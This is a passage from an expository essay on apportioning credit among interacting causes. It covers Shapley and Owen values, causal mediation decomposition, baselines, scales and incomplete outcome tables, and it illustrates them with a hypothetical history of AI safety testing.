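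This seems a reasonable description of the job market before anyone is hired, but a much less convincing one of what happened afterwards. One person took the job and did the work, but the Shapley value gives that person the same credit as each of the six who stayed idle.

### Causal responsibility, and who actually acted

Computer scientists have used the Shapley value to divide responsibility for events. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) first ask which groups of people could have prevented an event. A group scores 1 if it could have and 0 if not, and the Shapley value computed from these scores gives each person's share of responsibility. Baier and her colleagues say they chose the Shapley value from several possible measures "for its familiarity and its canonicity".

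In one of their cases, a prisoner dies if one guard loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third fires a gun that is already loaded. Preventing the death takes the third guard and either of the others. These two groups have the same structure as I + P and I + N, so the shares are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Baier and colleagues contrast these shares with an adaptation of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which depends only on the smallest group each person belongs to. That measure gives everyone 1/2, even though the third guard belongs to both groups.

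Baier and colleagues' approach also gives Suzy and Billy half the responsibility each when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle and Billy's arrives a moment too late. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives Billy a degree of responsibility of 0. Baier and colleagues defend the equal split by imagining two assassins who fire at the same person, neither knowing about the other. Which bullet arrives first is a matter of physics, but morally and legally we would hold both assassins responsible.

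This argument works well for blame among people who did the same thing with the same information, but it is weaker when people did different things. In the second history of the testing example, the office abandoned its draft rule because the companies had already agreed to test. The Shapley–Shubik index still gives the office 1/6 of the credit for the companies adopting the measure. Similarly, in Sempere's essay, a charity that promotes iodised salt gets half the credit if another organisation would have replaced it. The other half must then go to that organisation, which gets the same share as Leibniz does for calculus even though it never did the work.

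The natural reply is that the Shapley value measures potential contribution. It averages over situations that never arose, so a backup earns credit for what it could have done. This fits Shapley's original purpose of valuing a game for someone about to play it, and it can help in deciding whom to recruit or judging how much a project depends on one partner. A historian who wants to know who brought about the testing is asking about actual contribution.

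*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) draws a related distinction between forward-looking responsibility, which concerns people's power to affect an outcome, and backward-looking responsibility, which concerns what happened on a particular occasion. The formula can measure either kind if we change the table. For the firing squad of ten with only one live bullet, the 2021 game-theoretic account gives each marksman 1/10 of the forward-looking responsibility and gives all of the backward-looking responsibility to the one with the live bullet. These figures match Chockler and Halpern's degrees of blame and responsibility.

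A backward-looking calculation can still give credit to a backup that was never used. In the second history, with the idea in place, adoption would have failed only if both the researchers and the office had behaved differently, so the office gets 1/6. To exclude the office, we have to hold fixed the fact that no rule came into force, as the Halpern–Pearl definition allows. Adoption then needs both the idea and the researchers, so each gets half the credit. If we similarly leave out the six applicants who were never hired, the successful applicant's share rises from 1.79 to 50.

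## When ideas, people and institutions produce one another

So far we have calculated as if we could add or remove each of the three channels separately. In real histories, one channel often produces another. People join the field because of ideas, they found institutions, and those institutions fund new ideas. An idea also has effects only through someone who holds it, so even the 10 points that the idea scores alone in the testing example must come from somebody at a company who read about the method.

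The argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic persuaded people at Open Philanthropy, which in 2017 granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that part of the purpose was to get a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years and help with governance early on. Other people with the same worry went to work at OpenAI. In 2021 a group of its staff, including Chris Olah, left to found Anthropic, which has since funded more interpretability research.

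The order of these events does not show that each depended on the one before. Many of the staff who worried about AI might well have joined OpenAI without the grant, in which case it deserves little credit for what they did there.

### Counting a chain twice

In a simpler, invented chain, an idea persuades a woman to change careers, and she founds a testing office that raises the score from 0 to 100. Without the idea, she would stay in her old job and never found the office. Nobody else would act on the idea, and she would achieve nothing without the office. The score would stay at 0 if any one of the three were missing, so each has a but-for impact of 100, or 100% of the outcome.

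These impacts sum to 300. With complements like asbestos and smoking, the sum was too high because separate causes worked together. Here, the idea had its impact by attracting her, and she had hers by founding the office. The idea's impact therefore already includes hers, so adding the two counts hers twice.

Public health researchers have this problem too. In an example from *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies*, green space protects people from disease partly by reducing air pollution, so part of its effect is already in the figure for air pollution. This overlap is a second reason, besides interactions, why the shares of a disease attributed to different risk factors can sum to more than 100%. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* reports a total of almost 270% for ischaemic heart disease.

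The remedy is to estimate how much of green space's effect does *not* occur through air pollution, and combine only that part with the effect of air pollution. Suppose a lack of green space accounts for 20% of cases and air pollution for 30%. If the two were independent, fixing both would prevent 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% of cases. If half of green space's effect occurs through air pollution, fixing both would prevent only 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* makes such corrections using a table of overlaps, such as the part of fruit's benefit that comes from its fibre. The correction gives a better joint total, but doesn't settle whether green space or clean air should get the credit for the overlap.

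### Direct and indirect effects

In the testing example, the idea's but-for impact of 70 assumes that the researchers would have been present anyway. Suppose instead that the method drew most of them into the field, so that without it they would have been present with a probability of only 0.2. The office would have existed either way.

Without the idea, the researchers and the office together score 30, and the office alone scores 0. The expected score without the idea is therefore 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 0 = 6, so the idea's total effect is 100 − 6 = 94. Of this, 70 is a *direct effect*, the amount the idea adds if the researchers are present either way (100 − 30). The other 24 is an *indirect effect* through people, the further loss we would expect because the researchers might not have been there without the idea (30 − 6).

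The 70 is for the case where the method disappeared after the researchers had joined, and the 94 is for the case where nobody had ever thought of it. A historian who wants to know what AI testing owes to the method probably wants the 94, while a company deciding whether to stop using the method needs something closer to the 70.

The 94 is also an average over two possibilities, and we may never find out which was true. The idea's total effect was 70 if the researchers would have come anyway and 100 if they would not have.

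Adding the researchers' but-for impact of 40 to the idea's 94 would count some of the impact twice. The idea raises the probability that the researchers are present by 80 percentage points, so 0.8 × 40 = 32 of the researchers' 40 points are already included in the idea's 94.

That overlap is 32 instead of 24 because the researchers add 40 points to the office's work with the idea and 30 without it. We could therefore also split the idea's total effect into 62 direct and 32 indirect. An older technique multiplies the idea's effect on people by people's effect on the outcome. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* points out that this assumes the idea and people don't interact. Here they do, so the product is 32 if we use the researchers' effect with the idea and 24 if we use their effect without it.

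### The four-way decomposition

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a method that separates the 8 points by which the two splits differ. It divides the total effect into four parts, which involve mediation alone (the idea bringing in people), interaction alone, both or neither. With the office in place, the interaction between the idea and the researchers is 100 − 60 − 30 + 0 = 10.

| Component | What the idea does | Calculation | Points |
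|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Raises the score without the researchers | 60 − 0 | 60 |
| Reference interaction | Combines with researchers who would have come anyway | 10 × 0.2 | 2 |
| Mediated interaction | Combines with researchers it brought in | 10 × 0.8 | 8 |
| Pure indirect effect | Brings in researchers who would be useful even without it | 30 × 0.8 | 24 |
| Total effect | | | 94 |

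In symbols, let Y₁₁ be the score with both the idea and the researchers, Y₁₀ the score with only the idea, Y₀₁ the score with only the researchers, and Y₀₀ the score with neither. Let M₁ and M₀ be the probabilities that the researchers are present with and without the idea. Then the total effect is

*(Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀) × M₀ + (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀) × (M₁ − M₀) + (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) × (M₁ − M₀)*

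The 70/24 split counts the 8 points of mediated interaction as direct, while the 62/32 split counts them as indirect. VanderWeele leans towards the second split for measuring how much of an effect runs through a mediator, because the idea could not have produced those 8 points without bringing people in.

He tried the method on a genetic variant that raises the risk of lung cancer and is also associated with heavier smoking. He estimated that only about 6% of the extra risk came from the variant's effect on how much people smoked, and 55% from its interaction with smoking that would have happened anyway. Even with data on more than 3,000 people, the confidence interval for the 55% ran from 8% to 101%.

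Estimating the four components from data requires four assumptions about common causes. Apart from factors we have measured and adjusted for:

- nothing else both produced the idea and raised the score;
- nothing else both brought in the researchers and raised the score;
- nothing else both produced the idea and brought in the researchers;
- the idea did not itself produce some further factor that both brought in researchers and raised the score.

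AI safety history probably violates all four assumptions. An alarming accident could inspire a testing method, attract researchers and frighten companies into testing. The last assumption fails if newspaper coverage of the method both recruits researchers and puts pressure on companies. The controlled direct effect is the easiest component to estimate because it requires only the first two assumptions.

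Even if all four assumptions hold, the data give only averages over many cases, and a historian usually has just one. The decomposition is still useful for a single case because it shows which judgements the historian has to make, such as the 0.2.

The office might also depend on the idea. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* extends VanderWeele's method to chains like this, where an exposure affects one mediator and that mediator affects another. Suppose the office would have had only a 0.5 probability of existing without the idea, whether or not the researchers were there. The expected score without the idea becomes 0.2 × (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20) = 5, and the total effect rises from 94 to 95. The change is small because the office achieves little without a method.

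### Averaging only over causal orders

The Shapley value averages over every possible order, including those in which the office arrives before the method that inspired it. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, propose averaging only over orders that fit what we know about the causes. Their rule gives up only the symmetry axiom, as does crediting the channels in one fixed order. They argue that if one factor completely determines another, the two carry the same information and symmetry requires equal credit, although we might prefer to give all the credit to the one that came first.

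The rule was developed to explain the predictions of machine learning models. In one experiment, a neural network was trained on census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. A person's sex got a fairly small share of the credit under the ordinary Shapley value. When age, sex, native country and race were required to come before factors such as education and marital status, sex got the largest share, because it helps predict occupation, working hours and other later factors.

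We can apply the same restriction to the testing example.

| Orders allowed | Ideas | People | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| I, P, N only | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| N, P, I only | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Any order with I before P | 26.7 | 46.7 | 26.7 |

The last row of the table is for a historian who knows that the idea brought in the researchers but doesn't know how the office fits in. Frye and his co-authors call putting causes before their effects the *distal* approach, and the reverse the *proximate* approach. They recommend the distal approach for explaining an outcome by its root causes. Yet when the idea comes first in our example, it gets only 10 points, its lowest share in the table.

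This is because our outcome table scores the idea alone as if it had recruited nobody. In the census experiment, knowing someone's sex also changed what the calculation assumed about their occupation and hours, so sex got credit for its effects through occupation and hours. To credit the idea for its effects through the people it recruits, we have to change the table's scores as well as the orders.

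### Letting effects follow their causes

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) change the scores but keep all the orders in which factors can be added. When they add a factor, they let everything it causes change too, but not things that are merely correlated with it. Suppose one funder paid for both the method and the researchers' salaries. Wherever we find the method we will also find researchers, so a rule based on correlations, like the one Frye and his co-authors use, might credit the method with bringing them in. Heskes and colleagues instead consider what would happen if someone introduced the method, which in this case would bring in no researchers.

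Their method is also for machine learning models, but we can adapt it to the version of the example in which the idea attracts researchers and the office is always there. The starting score is now 6, because the researchers might have come without the idea. If we add the idea first, it brings in the researchers and raises the score to 100, so the idea gets 94 and the researchers get 0. If we add the researchers first, they raise the score from 6 to 30 and get 24, and the idea gets the remaining 70. Averaging the two orders gives the idea 82 and the researchers 12.

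| Rule, with the office in place | Starting score | Ideas | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| Causal Shapley value, both orders | 6 | 82 | 12 |
| Causal Shapley value, idea first | 6 | 94 | 0 |

Heskes and his co-authors show the same contrast with a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October 2012 and 6,241 for a day in December, both at about 13°C, which is cool for October and warm for December. A rule that ignored causal links attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. A rule that put season first gave nearly all the credit to season, because season affects temperature. The causal Shapley value gave credit to both season and temperature.

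Heskes and colleagues think that putting causes first may suit events with a clear order in time, and cite psychological work suggesting that people tend to trace credit and blame back to the root cause. But they show that the result can depend on a causal link even when that link has no strength. In their example, a program outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The average output is 1/2, so when the output is 1, there is 1/2 to divide and each input gets 1/4. If we then assume that the first input comes before the second but has no influence on it, the asymmetric shares become 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second.

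A historian could make the same jump by accident. Allowing only the order I, P, N gives shares of 10, 60 and 30, even if the researchers had never heard of the method when they joined. Dates alone are therefore a poor reason to restrict the orders. We also need some evidence that the idea brought the researchers in.

Putting root causes first also makes the credit depend on how far back we trace the causes. The researchers get nothing in the last row of the table because the idea was certain to attract them. If we traced the causes one step further back, to a teacher whose lectures were certain to inspire the idea, the teacher would get the 94 and the idea would get nothing. The researchers did the work either way, so the average over both orders seems better when the aim is to recognise people's contributions.

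We can't use any of these rules to discover the causal order. *shapr* (2025), a software package that calculates asymmetric and causal Shapley values, requires the user to supply the order and, for causal values, to specify where there might be hidden common causes. Two historians who disagree about who inspired whom will enter different orders and get different shares.

### The same people without the idea

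Many of these calculations need a score for the researchers without the idea. If they are experienced engineers who would have improvised their own tests, we can fairly easily imagine them without the method, and a score of 20 seems reasonable. This is much harder if the idea came from one of them. Olah's approach to interpretability came out of his work, so removing it means imagining an Olah with different interests. An office that exists to apply one method raises a similar difficulty, since we can't say whom it would have hired without the method or what they would have done.

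Frye and his co-authors found that the usual way of calculating Shapley values for a model can produce impossible combinations from the census data, such as pairing "never married" with "husband". Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that whether this matters depends on what we want to explain. A computer model will make a prediction for a husband who has never married, so the combination can help explain how the model works, but not what determines real people's incomes, because no such husbands exist. A historian is always trying to explain the real world, and has no program that will return a score for an impossible history.

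Some philosophers would let us imagine the combination anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* describes Reutlinger's proposal to set a factor to the value we want by a small miracle, in the style of David Lewis, and see what follows. For example, everyone might forget the method the day after the researchers are hired. This gives the direct effect of 70 a meaning, but we still have to decide how much of their skill the researchers would lose along with the method. If most of their training was in the method, the researchers and the office might score 5 without it instead of 30, which would make the idea's direct effect 95.

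If a combination makes no sense even with a miracle, we should remove it from the outcome table. Suppose the researchers could not have existed as a group without the idea. We would then remove the rows for P and P + N, and we could no longer use the idea's but-for impact of 70, which relied on the score for P + N. Removing the idea would now remove the researchers too and leave only the office, so the idea's but-for impact would be 100. The only orders left are those with the idea before the researchers, and averaging over them gives 26.7 to the idea, 46.7 to the researchers and 26.7 to the office. If the office also could not have existed without the researchers, the only order left is I, P, N, and the shares are 10, 60 and 30.

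In the extreme case, the idea was certain to attract the researchers and they were certain to found the office, so only two rows remain, one with no channels and one with all three. Any three shares that sum to 100 fit those two rows equally well, so an evaluator could reasonably treat the whole chain as a single cause. To divide the credit, the evaluator would have to look for places where a similar chain broke, such as a country where researchers took up the same method but nobody founded an office.

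## Which divisions are facts and which are conventions

If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each one's contribution by counting the bricks they laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. The geneticist Richard Lewontin uses these two cases in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974) to argue that when causes interact, we cannot say how much of a single event each one produced. He thinks it makes just as little sense to credit some inches of a man's height to his genes and the rest to his environment.

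Some contributions to AI testing can be counted separately. Suppose companies run 40 different tests, of which the researchers wrote 25 and the office's staff wrote 15. Those numbers are facts, and they stay the same under any rule for dividing credit. The published method's contribution can't be counted this way because all 40 tests rely on it, so its share of the credit depends on which rule is used.

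Lewontin mainly criticizes the analysis of variance, a popular way around this problem. Statisticians use it to measure how much of the *variation* in height across a population goes with differences in genes, rather than how much of one man's height comes from his genes. It always produces an answer, but the answer depends on which population we choose.

Suppose that in a country with no testing office, half the companies have the method and half, independently, have the researchers. According to the outcome table, a quarter of the companies score 0, a quarter 10, a quarter 20 and a quarter 70. People account for 55% of the variance in these scores, ideas for 31%, and the interaction for 14%. If 90% of the companies had the method instead, people would account for 87% and ideas for only 9%, although the method would be just as useful to each company.

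Removing a source of variation can increase the total variance, which Lewontin takes as a sign that the technique does not really separate causes. The variance in the first group of companies is 725. If every company had the method, half would score 10 and half 70, and the variance would rise to 900.

He allows one exception, for additive effects. Each cause then makes the same difference whatever the other causes are doing, so the make-up of the population does not matter.

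### Contributing and making a difference

Sober agrees with much of this but thinks additivity is the wrong criterion. He distinguishes how much a cause *contributed* from how much *difference* it made. A question about contribution should have a local answer, one we can find by examining the individual case and the process at work in it. If gravity and electricity both pull on a particle, for example, we can measure each force on that particle. A question about difference compares the case with an alternative, which often lies outside the case.

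Even when the effects of two causes are additive, we may not be able to say how much each contributed to a particular outcome. Suppose that switching from one strain of corn to another adds 3 inches of height whichever fertiliser we use, and that switching fertiliser adds 1 inch whichever strain we plant. These effects are additive, but we still can't say how many inches of a particular plant's height came from its genes. The 3 inches is only the difference between two strains, and there is no plant without genes to compare them with.

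Additivity is not necessary for a local answer either. Sober imagines that plants grow by accumulating "height particles", some from their genes and some from their environment. We could then count the particles from each source in a single plant, even if the effects were not additive, such as when richer soil causes the genes to supply more particles. He concludes that a local answer needs a common currency in which all the causes make their contributions.

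The 25 tests and the 15 tests are counted in the same unit, so they measure what the researchers and the office contributed to the set, but not what difference either made. Without the office, the researchers might have written all 40 tests or given up after five. To find out, we would have to look beyond the tests, perhaps at a country with similar researchers and no office.

The philosopher Robert Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, argues that a common unit is neither sufficient nor necessary for comparing how much two causes contributed. He imagines two lightning bolts striking a pool of chemicals at once. One has more energy than the other, but it takes both to start a particular reaction. Both bolts can be measured in energy, yet he sees no basis for giving the larger one more credit for the reaction. He also imagines calling his dog on a windy heath just as a gust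 blows the dog towards him. A call and a gust have no common unit, but we can still compare how far each one moved the dog.

In his view, the answer depends on whether the effects are *separable*, which requires that at least one of the causes could have produced some of the effect by itself. This seems right about comparing causes, but it does not give us a way to divide their joint effect. The dog example is easy because the total is the sum of the two distances. In the testing example, ideas alone score 10 and people alone score 20, so their effects count as separable and we can sensibly compare the differences they make, but the 40 points they produce only together still belong to neither.

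Northcott adds that causes can be equally important in absolute terms and still differ when we compare them with realistic alternatives. Nobody can speak without a brain or without vocal cords, but a hoarse throat impairs speech slightly, while a major stroke can impair it severely. Similarly, even if testing requires both the office and the research group, an evaluator could ask how much testing would suffer if the office lost half its budget or the group lost its leader.

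### The choice of baseline

Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, offers a formula for the difference a cause makes:

*E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)*

Here E is the amount of the effect, C₁ is the cause as it actually was, C₀ is the alternative we compare it with, and W is the background, which is the same in both terms. But-for impact is the special case in which C₀ is the cause's absence, but absence is often the wrong comparison. In sport, the effect of bringing on a substitute depends on which player comes off. Anyone who asks how many Iraqi children died because of international sanctions has to say whether the alternative was milder sanctions, no sanctions, development aid or military action.

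The choice of alternative depends on what we want to know, but Northcott denies that this makes the result a matter of opinion: "Relativity does not imply subjectivity." A compass bearing also depends on where we take it from, but it has a right answer once we fix the place. Two historians who compare the same event with different alternatives can therefore both be correct.

In the testing example, we assumed that nothing would replace a missing channel. Suppose instead that the method came from one laboratory, and that there was a 50% chance somebody else would have supplied it if that laboratory had not. Each score without the laboratory's idea is then halfway between the old scores with and without the idea.

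| Other channels present | With the laboratory's idea | Without it, no replacement | Without it, 50% chance of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| P | 70 | 20 | 45 |
| N | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| P + N | 100 | 30 | 65 |

With the new scores, the Shapley share for ideas falls from 45 to 22.5, while the share for people rises from 35 to 42.5 and the share for institutions from 20 to 30. The new shares sum to 95 because companies would now score 5 on average even without the laboratory, the researchers or the office, and the Shapley value divides only what those three add to that.

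As the chance of a replacement rises from 0 to 1, the idea's share falls steadily from 45 to 0, while the researchers' share rises from 35 to 50 and the office's from 20 to 40. The idea's share is no longer the largest once the chance passes 1/6, and it becomes the smallest once the chance passes about 0.38.

The old scores are the right ones for measuring how much the method contributed to testing, because that depends on what would have happened if nobody had thought of it, while the new scores are right for measuring the laboratory's contribution. People can choose which contribution to measure, but they can't choose the 50%, which is an estimate of what other people would have done and can be badly wrong.

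A single case may not have one correct probability. A thin man with healthy habits whose relatives had cancer has a low risk of the disease if we class him with other thin, healthy people, but perhaps a high one if we class him with men who share his family history. Similarly, we could class the method with other testing methods, which several groups might tend to invent at about the same time, or with that laboratory's other papers, which perhaps nobody else would have written. Northcott admits the difficulty but points out that biologists rely on such probabilities all the time, and he doubts that historians are much worse off.

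### The choice of units

So far the researchers have counted as one channel. Suppose there are two of them, and neither can achieve anything without the other. Counting them separately changes the Shapley shares, even though the outcome is still 100 and everyone does the same work.

| How we count people | Ideas | People, in total | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Two individuals, both needed | 40.8 | 38.3 | 20.8 |
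| Three individuals, all needed | 39 | 39.5 | 21.5 |
| Two individuals, either one enough | 49.2 | 31.7 | 19.2 |

The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members, so people counted as one group get half of the 40 points they produce together with ideas. If the group is instead counted as two indispensable individuals, the interaction has three members and people get two thirds. With three such individuals, people overtake ideas in total credit. But if either of two individuals could do the whole job, counting them separately lowers the group's total, because they then compete as substitutes.

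The effect can be much larger. In Sempere's example of an Indian state's vaccination programme, the charity's reminders cost $100,000 and lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations. If the government is one body, the charity gets credit for half of them, at $0.40 each. Sempere then supposes that the government is ten organisations, all of them necessary. The extra vaccinations now depend on eleven parties, so the charity gets credit for only about 45,000, at $2.20 each. The government's cost per vaccination falls only slightly, from $18.46 to about $17.

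Sempere notes that the charity still looks like the better use of money, and suggests that this conclusion may be robust to how we group the agents. It holds for a division into ten, but with 85 or more necessary bodies with equal budgets, the charity would look less cost-effective than the government. A public health system could easily have that many, counting its ministries, hospitals and suppliers.

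According to *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025), Owen extended the Shapley value in 1977 to players who have already formed groups, or "unions". The Owen value first uses the Shapley value to divide the outcome among the groups, then uses it again to divide each group's amount among its members. Averaging over only the orders of arrival in which each group's members arrive consecutively gives the same result. With the two researchers as a group, 12 of the 24 orders remain. As a group, people keep their 35 points, and each researcher gets 17.5.

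Owen derived the rule from five axioms. Efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom are the same as Shapley's. The other two replace Shapley's symmetry axiom and require that interchangeable members of the same group get equal shares and that interchangeable groups get equal totals.

The Owen value prevents a group from gaining credit merely by listing more of its members, but somebody still has to decide what the groups are. If we group the idea and the researchers as a "research community", that community gets 85 and the office's share falls from 20 to 15. The researcher who devised the method could plausibly belong under ideas or under people. The outcome table doesn't show which grouping is right, and the groups may well prefer one over another.

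### The choice of scale

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of adopting a safety measure by default. Cause A alone raises the chance to 20%, cause B alone raises it to 30%, and both together raise it to 60%. A adds 10 percentage points and B adds 20, but together they add 50, so the interaction is 20 points. In ratios, however, A doubles the chance, B triples it, and both together multiply it by six, which is 2 × 3. On a log scale, where multiplication becomes addition, there is therefore no interaction.

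VanderWeele and Knol (2014) explain in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that if two causes both affect an outcome and do not interact on the additive scale, they must interact on the multiplicative scale, and vice versa. Claiming that two causes interact without naming the scale therefore adds little to claiming that both have some effect.

Shares can also change with the scale. For the same four probabilities, the Shapley value gives A 40% of the increase and B 60% on the probability scale, but 39% and 61% on the logarithmic scale. The difference is small in this case.

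A purpose can favour one scale over another. VanderWeele and Knol cite data in which asbestos exposure is associated with a rise in lung cancer risk from 0.11% to 0.67% among non-smokers, and from 0.95% to 4.5% among smokers. The risk is about six times as high with asbestos for non-smokers and just under five times as high for smokers, so the ratio is larger for non-smokers. But removing asbestos from the homes of 1,000 smokers would prevent about 36 cases, against about 6 for 1,000 non-smokers. If there is not enough money to clear every home, we should start with the smokers, and only the differences in risk show this. Likewise, campaign A doubles the chance of adoption with or without B, but it adds 30 percentage points where B is already at work and only 10 elsewhere, so a funder who can run A at only one company should choose one where B is at work.

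The score out of 100 in the testing example is also a choice. Suppose each of the first 20 points prevents four times as much harm as each later point, because even crude tests catch the most dangerous models. If each later point counts as one unit of harm prevented, the full outcome is 160 units, and the Shapley shares are 65 for ideas, 70 for people and 25 for institutions. People get the largest share because they can reach a score of 20 on their own. If we care about harm, this scale is better than the original, so the choice is not arbitrary, even though we couldn't make it from the outcome table alone.

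### What does not depend on these choices

People have now taken first place from ideas in three different ways, but the office has never overtaken the researchers. The researchers add at least as much as the office, with or without the idea. Alone, the researchers score 20 and the office scores 0. With the idea in place, the researchers bring the score to 70 and the office brings it to 60. Stretching or compressing the scale cannot reverse this order, because a higher score remains higher. Any rule that treats channels alike and never gives less credit for adding more will therefore rank people at least as high as institutions.

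Ideas and people have no such fixed order. Alone, people score 20 and ideas score 10, but alongside the office, ideas score 60 and people score 30. Any rule for splitting credit has to weight these two comparisons, and reasonable rules weight them differently.

A historian can check for this kind of dominance without calculating any shares, just by knowing which score in each pair is higher. But the dominance applies to whole channels, and not necessarily to each person in them. Under the Shapley value, each of two indispensable researchers gets 19.2 points, slightly less than the office's 20.8. Dominance also depends on what the channels could do rather than on who acted, so it would still hold if the office had done the persuading and the researchers had been the backup.

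### In defence of conventions

Some philosophers think there are more facts here than this account allows. In *Causation comes in degrees*, Demirtas (2022) argues against the view, shared by Baron and colleagues, that causation is all or nothing. He points out how much ordinary thought depends on degrees of causation, as when we ask which of two factories contributed more to the pollution of a river. If he is right, there may be a fact about which of two causes was more of a cause, even when their effects interact. That would still not give us shares, because degrees, like Chockler and Halpern's, don't have to sum to a fixed total.

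People often have to divide credit or blame anyway. American courts do this when a defective product and a careless user together cause an injury. The manufacturer may be liable without having been at fault, so there is no negligence to compare with the user's. Strassfeld describes a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court of California allowed the comparison, while acknowledging the complaint that it was like comparing apples and oranges. One of the judges thought it was closer to comparing a quart of milk with a metal bar three feet long. By 1992, at least sixteen states had adopted rules that weighed the parties' causal contributions, alone or together with their fault, in at least some cases.

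Strassfeld expects any system of causal apportionment to be rough, and doubts that anyone will devise a sophisticated one. But he argues that when a court must divide damages and cannot compare fault, a rough causal comparison is the most useful tool it has.

A convention can be useful even if it does not describe a natural fact. Listing co-authors alphabetically is easy and avoids arguments, and readers who know the rule do not mistake the first author for the main contributor. The Shapley value has similar advantages: it divides the whole amount, gives the same answer to everyone who starts from the same table of values for each combination of contributors, and can be agreed on before people know who will benefit.

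Some conventions are better than others for a given purpose. If a funder announced that it would reward organisations by their Shapley values, a research group could gain by registering as two organisations that each depend on the other. The funder would therefore do better to use the Owen value and fix the groups in advance.

The claim that ideas were responsible for 45% of the testing is true if credit is divided by the Shapley value, people are treated as a single channel, nothing would have replaced a missing idea, and every point on the score counts equally. Reporting the figure without these conditions wrongly presents it as a measurement. Readers who know the conditions can check the figure or replace it with one that suits a different purpose.

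The table below sorts the quantities by what is needed to determine them. The first row applies only once the channels, the scale and the meaning of "absent" are settled, and in a real history someone has to settle them first.

| What fixes the quantity | Examples |
|---|---|
| The outcome table | But-for impacts of 70, 40 and 30; the 40 points that ideas and people produce only together; the sets of channels sufficient for adoption at a score of 60; people adding at least as much as institutions |
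| The outcome table, once we choose a baseline | The but-for impact of one laboratory's paper, which is 70 if nobody would have replaced it and 35 if there was a 50% chance that somebody would; whether there are 100 or 95 points to divide; the effect of halving the office's budget |
| Added axioms | Shapley shares of 45, 35 and 20; the Owen value's 17.5 points for each researcher; any split of the 40 joint points between ideas and people |
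| Nothing (undefined) | The percentage of testing that was "really" due to ideas, with no rule stated; the score for a combination of channels that could not have existed |

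## Estimating what would have happened with only some channels present

Every rule for dividing credit needs scores from an outcome table, but we can observe only the row in which the idea, the researchers and the office were all present. A historian might estimate the row with none of them from how companies behaved before any of the three arrived, though other things will have changed since. The other six rows, with only one or two of the three present, describe situations that never happened.

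### How much partial knowledge settles

Suppose we know only that the score was 100 with all three channels, that it would have been 0 with none, and that adding a channel never lowers it. Ideas would get all the credit if the score were 100 whenever they were present and 0 whenever they were absent. They would get none if the score depended only on people. Both cases fit what we know, so the Shapley share of ideas could be anything from 0 to 100. The same is true of people and institutions.

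Now suppose we also have good evidence for the three but-for impacts of 70, 40 and 30. Subtracting each from 100 gives the rows with one channel missing: 30 for P + N, 60 for I + N and 70 for I + P. That leaves only the scores for each channel alone, which we can call *i*, *p* and *n*. The Shapley share of ideas is then

*i/3 + (70 − p)/6 + (60 − n)/6 + 70/3 = 45 + i/3 − (p + n)/6*

The same steps give *30 + p/3 − (i + n)/6* for people and *25 + n/3 − (i + p)/6* for institutions.

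If no channel does harm, a channel alone cannot score more than any pair that contains it. The idea belongs to pairs that score 70 and 60, so *i* is at most 60. The researchers and the office both belong to the pair that scores 30, so *p* and *n* are at most 30. The share of ideas is largest, at 65, when *i* is 60 and *p* and *n* are 0, and smallest, at 35, when *i* is 0 and *p* and *n* are 30. The same method gives the other limits, including those for someone who knows the solo scores but not the but-for impacts.

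| What we know besides the totals of 0 and 100 | Ideas | People | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–100 | 0–100 | 0–100 |
| What each channel does alone (10, 20, 0) | 5–60 | 12–68 | 0–55 |
| But-for impacts (70, 40, 30) | 35–65 | 15–40 | 10–35 |
| The whole table | 45 | 35 | 20 |

In the third row, the ranges for ideas and people overlap, but ideas always get at least as much credit as people. The share of ideas minus the share of people is *15 + (i − p)/2*, which is never negative because *p* is at most 30. Ideas also get at least 5 points more than institutions. We can't tell whether people or institutions get more credit.

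Learning what the idea would do alone (*i*) would be the most useful next step, because *i* has the widest range. Learning that *i* is 10 would narrow the range for ideas' share of the credit from 35–65 to about 38–48.

*Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games* (Úradník, Sychrovský and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each player fills in the missing scores with the values that favour that player most. The players' claims then add up to more than there is to divide. Here the most favourable claims are 65, 40 and 35, which sum to 140. (The but-for impacts also sum to 140, by coincidence.) The paper makes a stronger assumption than ours, that separate groups always achieve at least as much together as they would in total apart. This excludes pure substitutes such as Newton and Leibniz. The paper also examines which missing score to investigate first when each one takes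 a lot of work to find. For some kinds of game, the excess nearly disappears once the number of scores found is roughly proportional to the number of players, although the full table grows exponentially.

Another option is to calculate a single share from the known rows alone. *A Partially Defined Game with Costs* (2024) credits Willson with first studying games with missing scores and with proposing a version of the Shapley value that does this. That version gives a definite answer only by adding another convention, because the missing rows are still unknown.

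### Tracing the process

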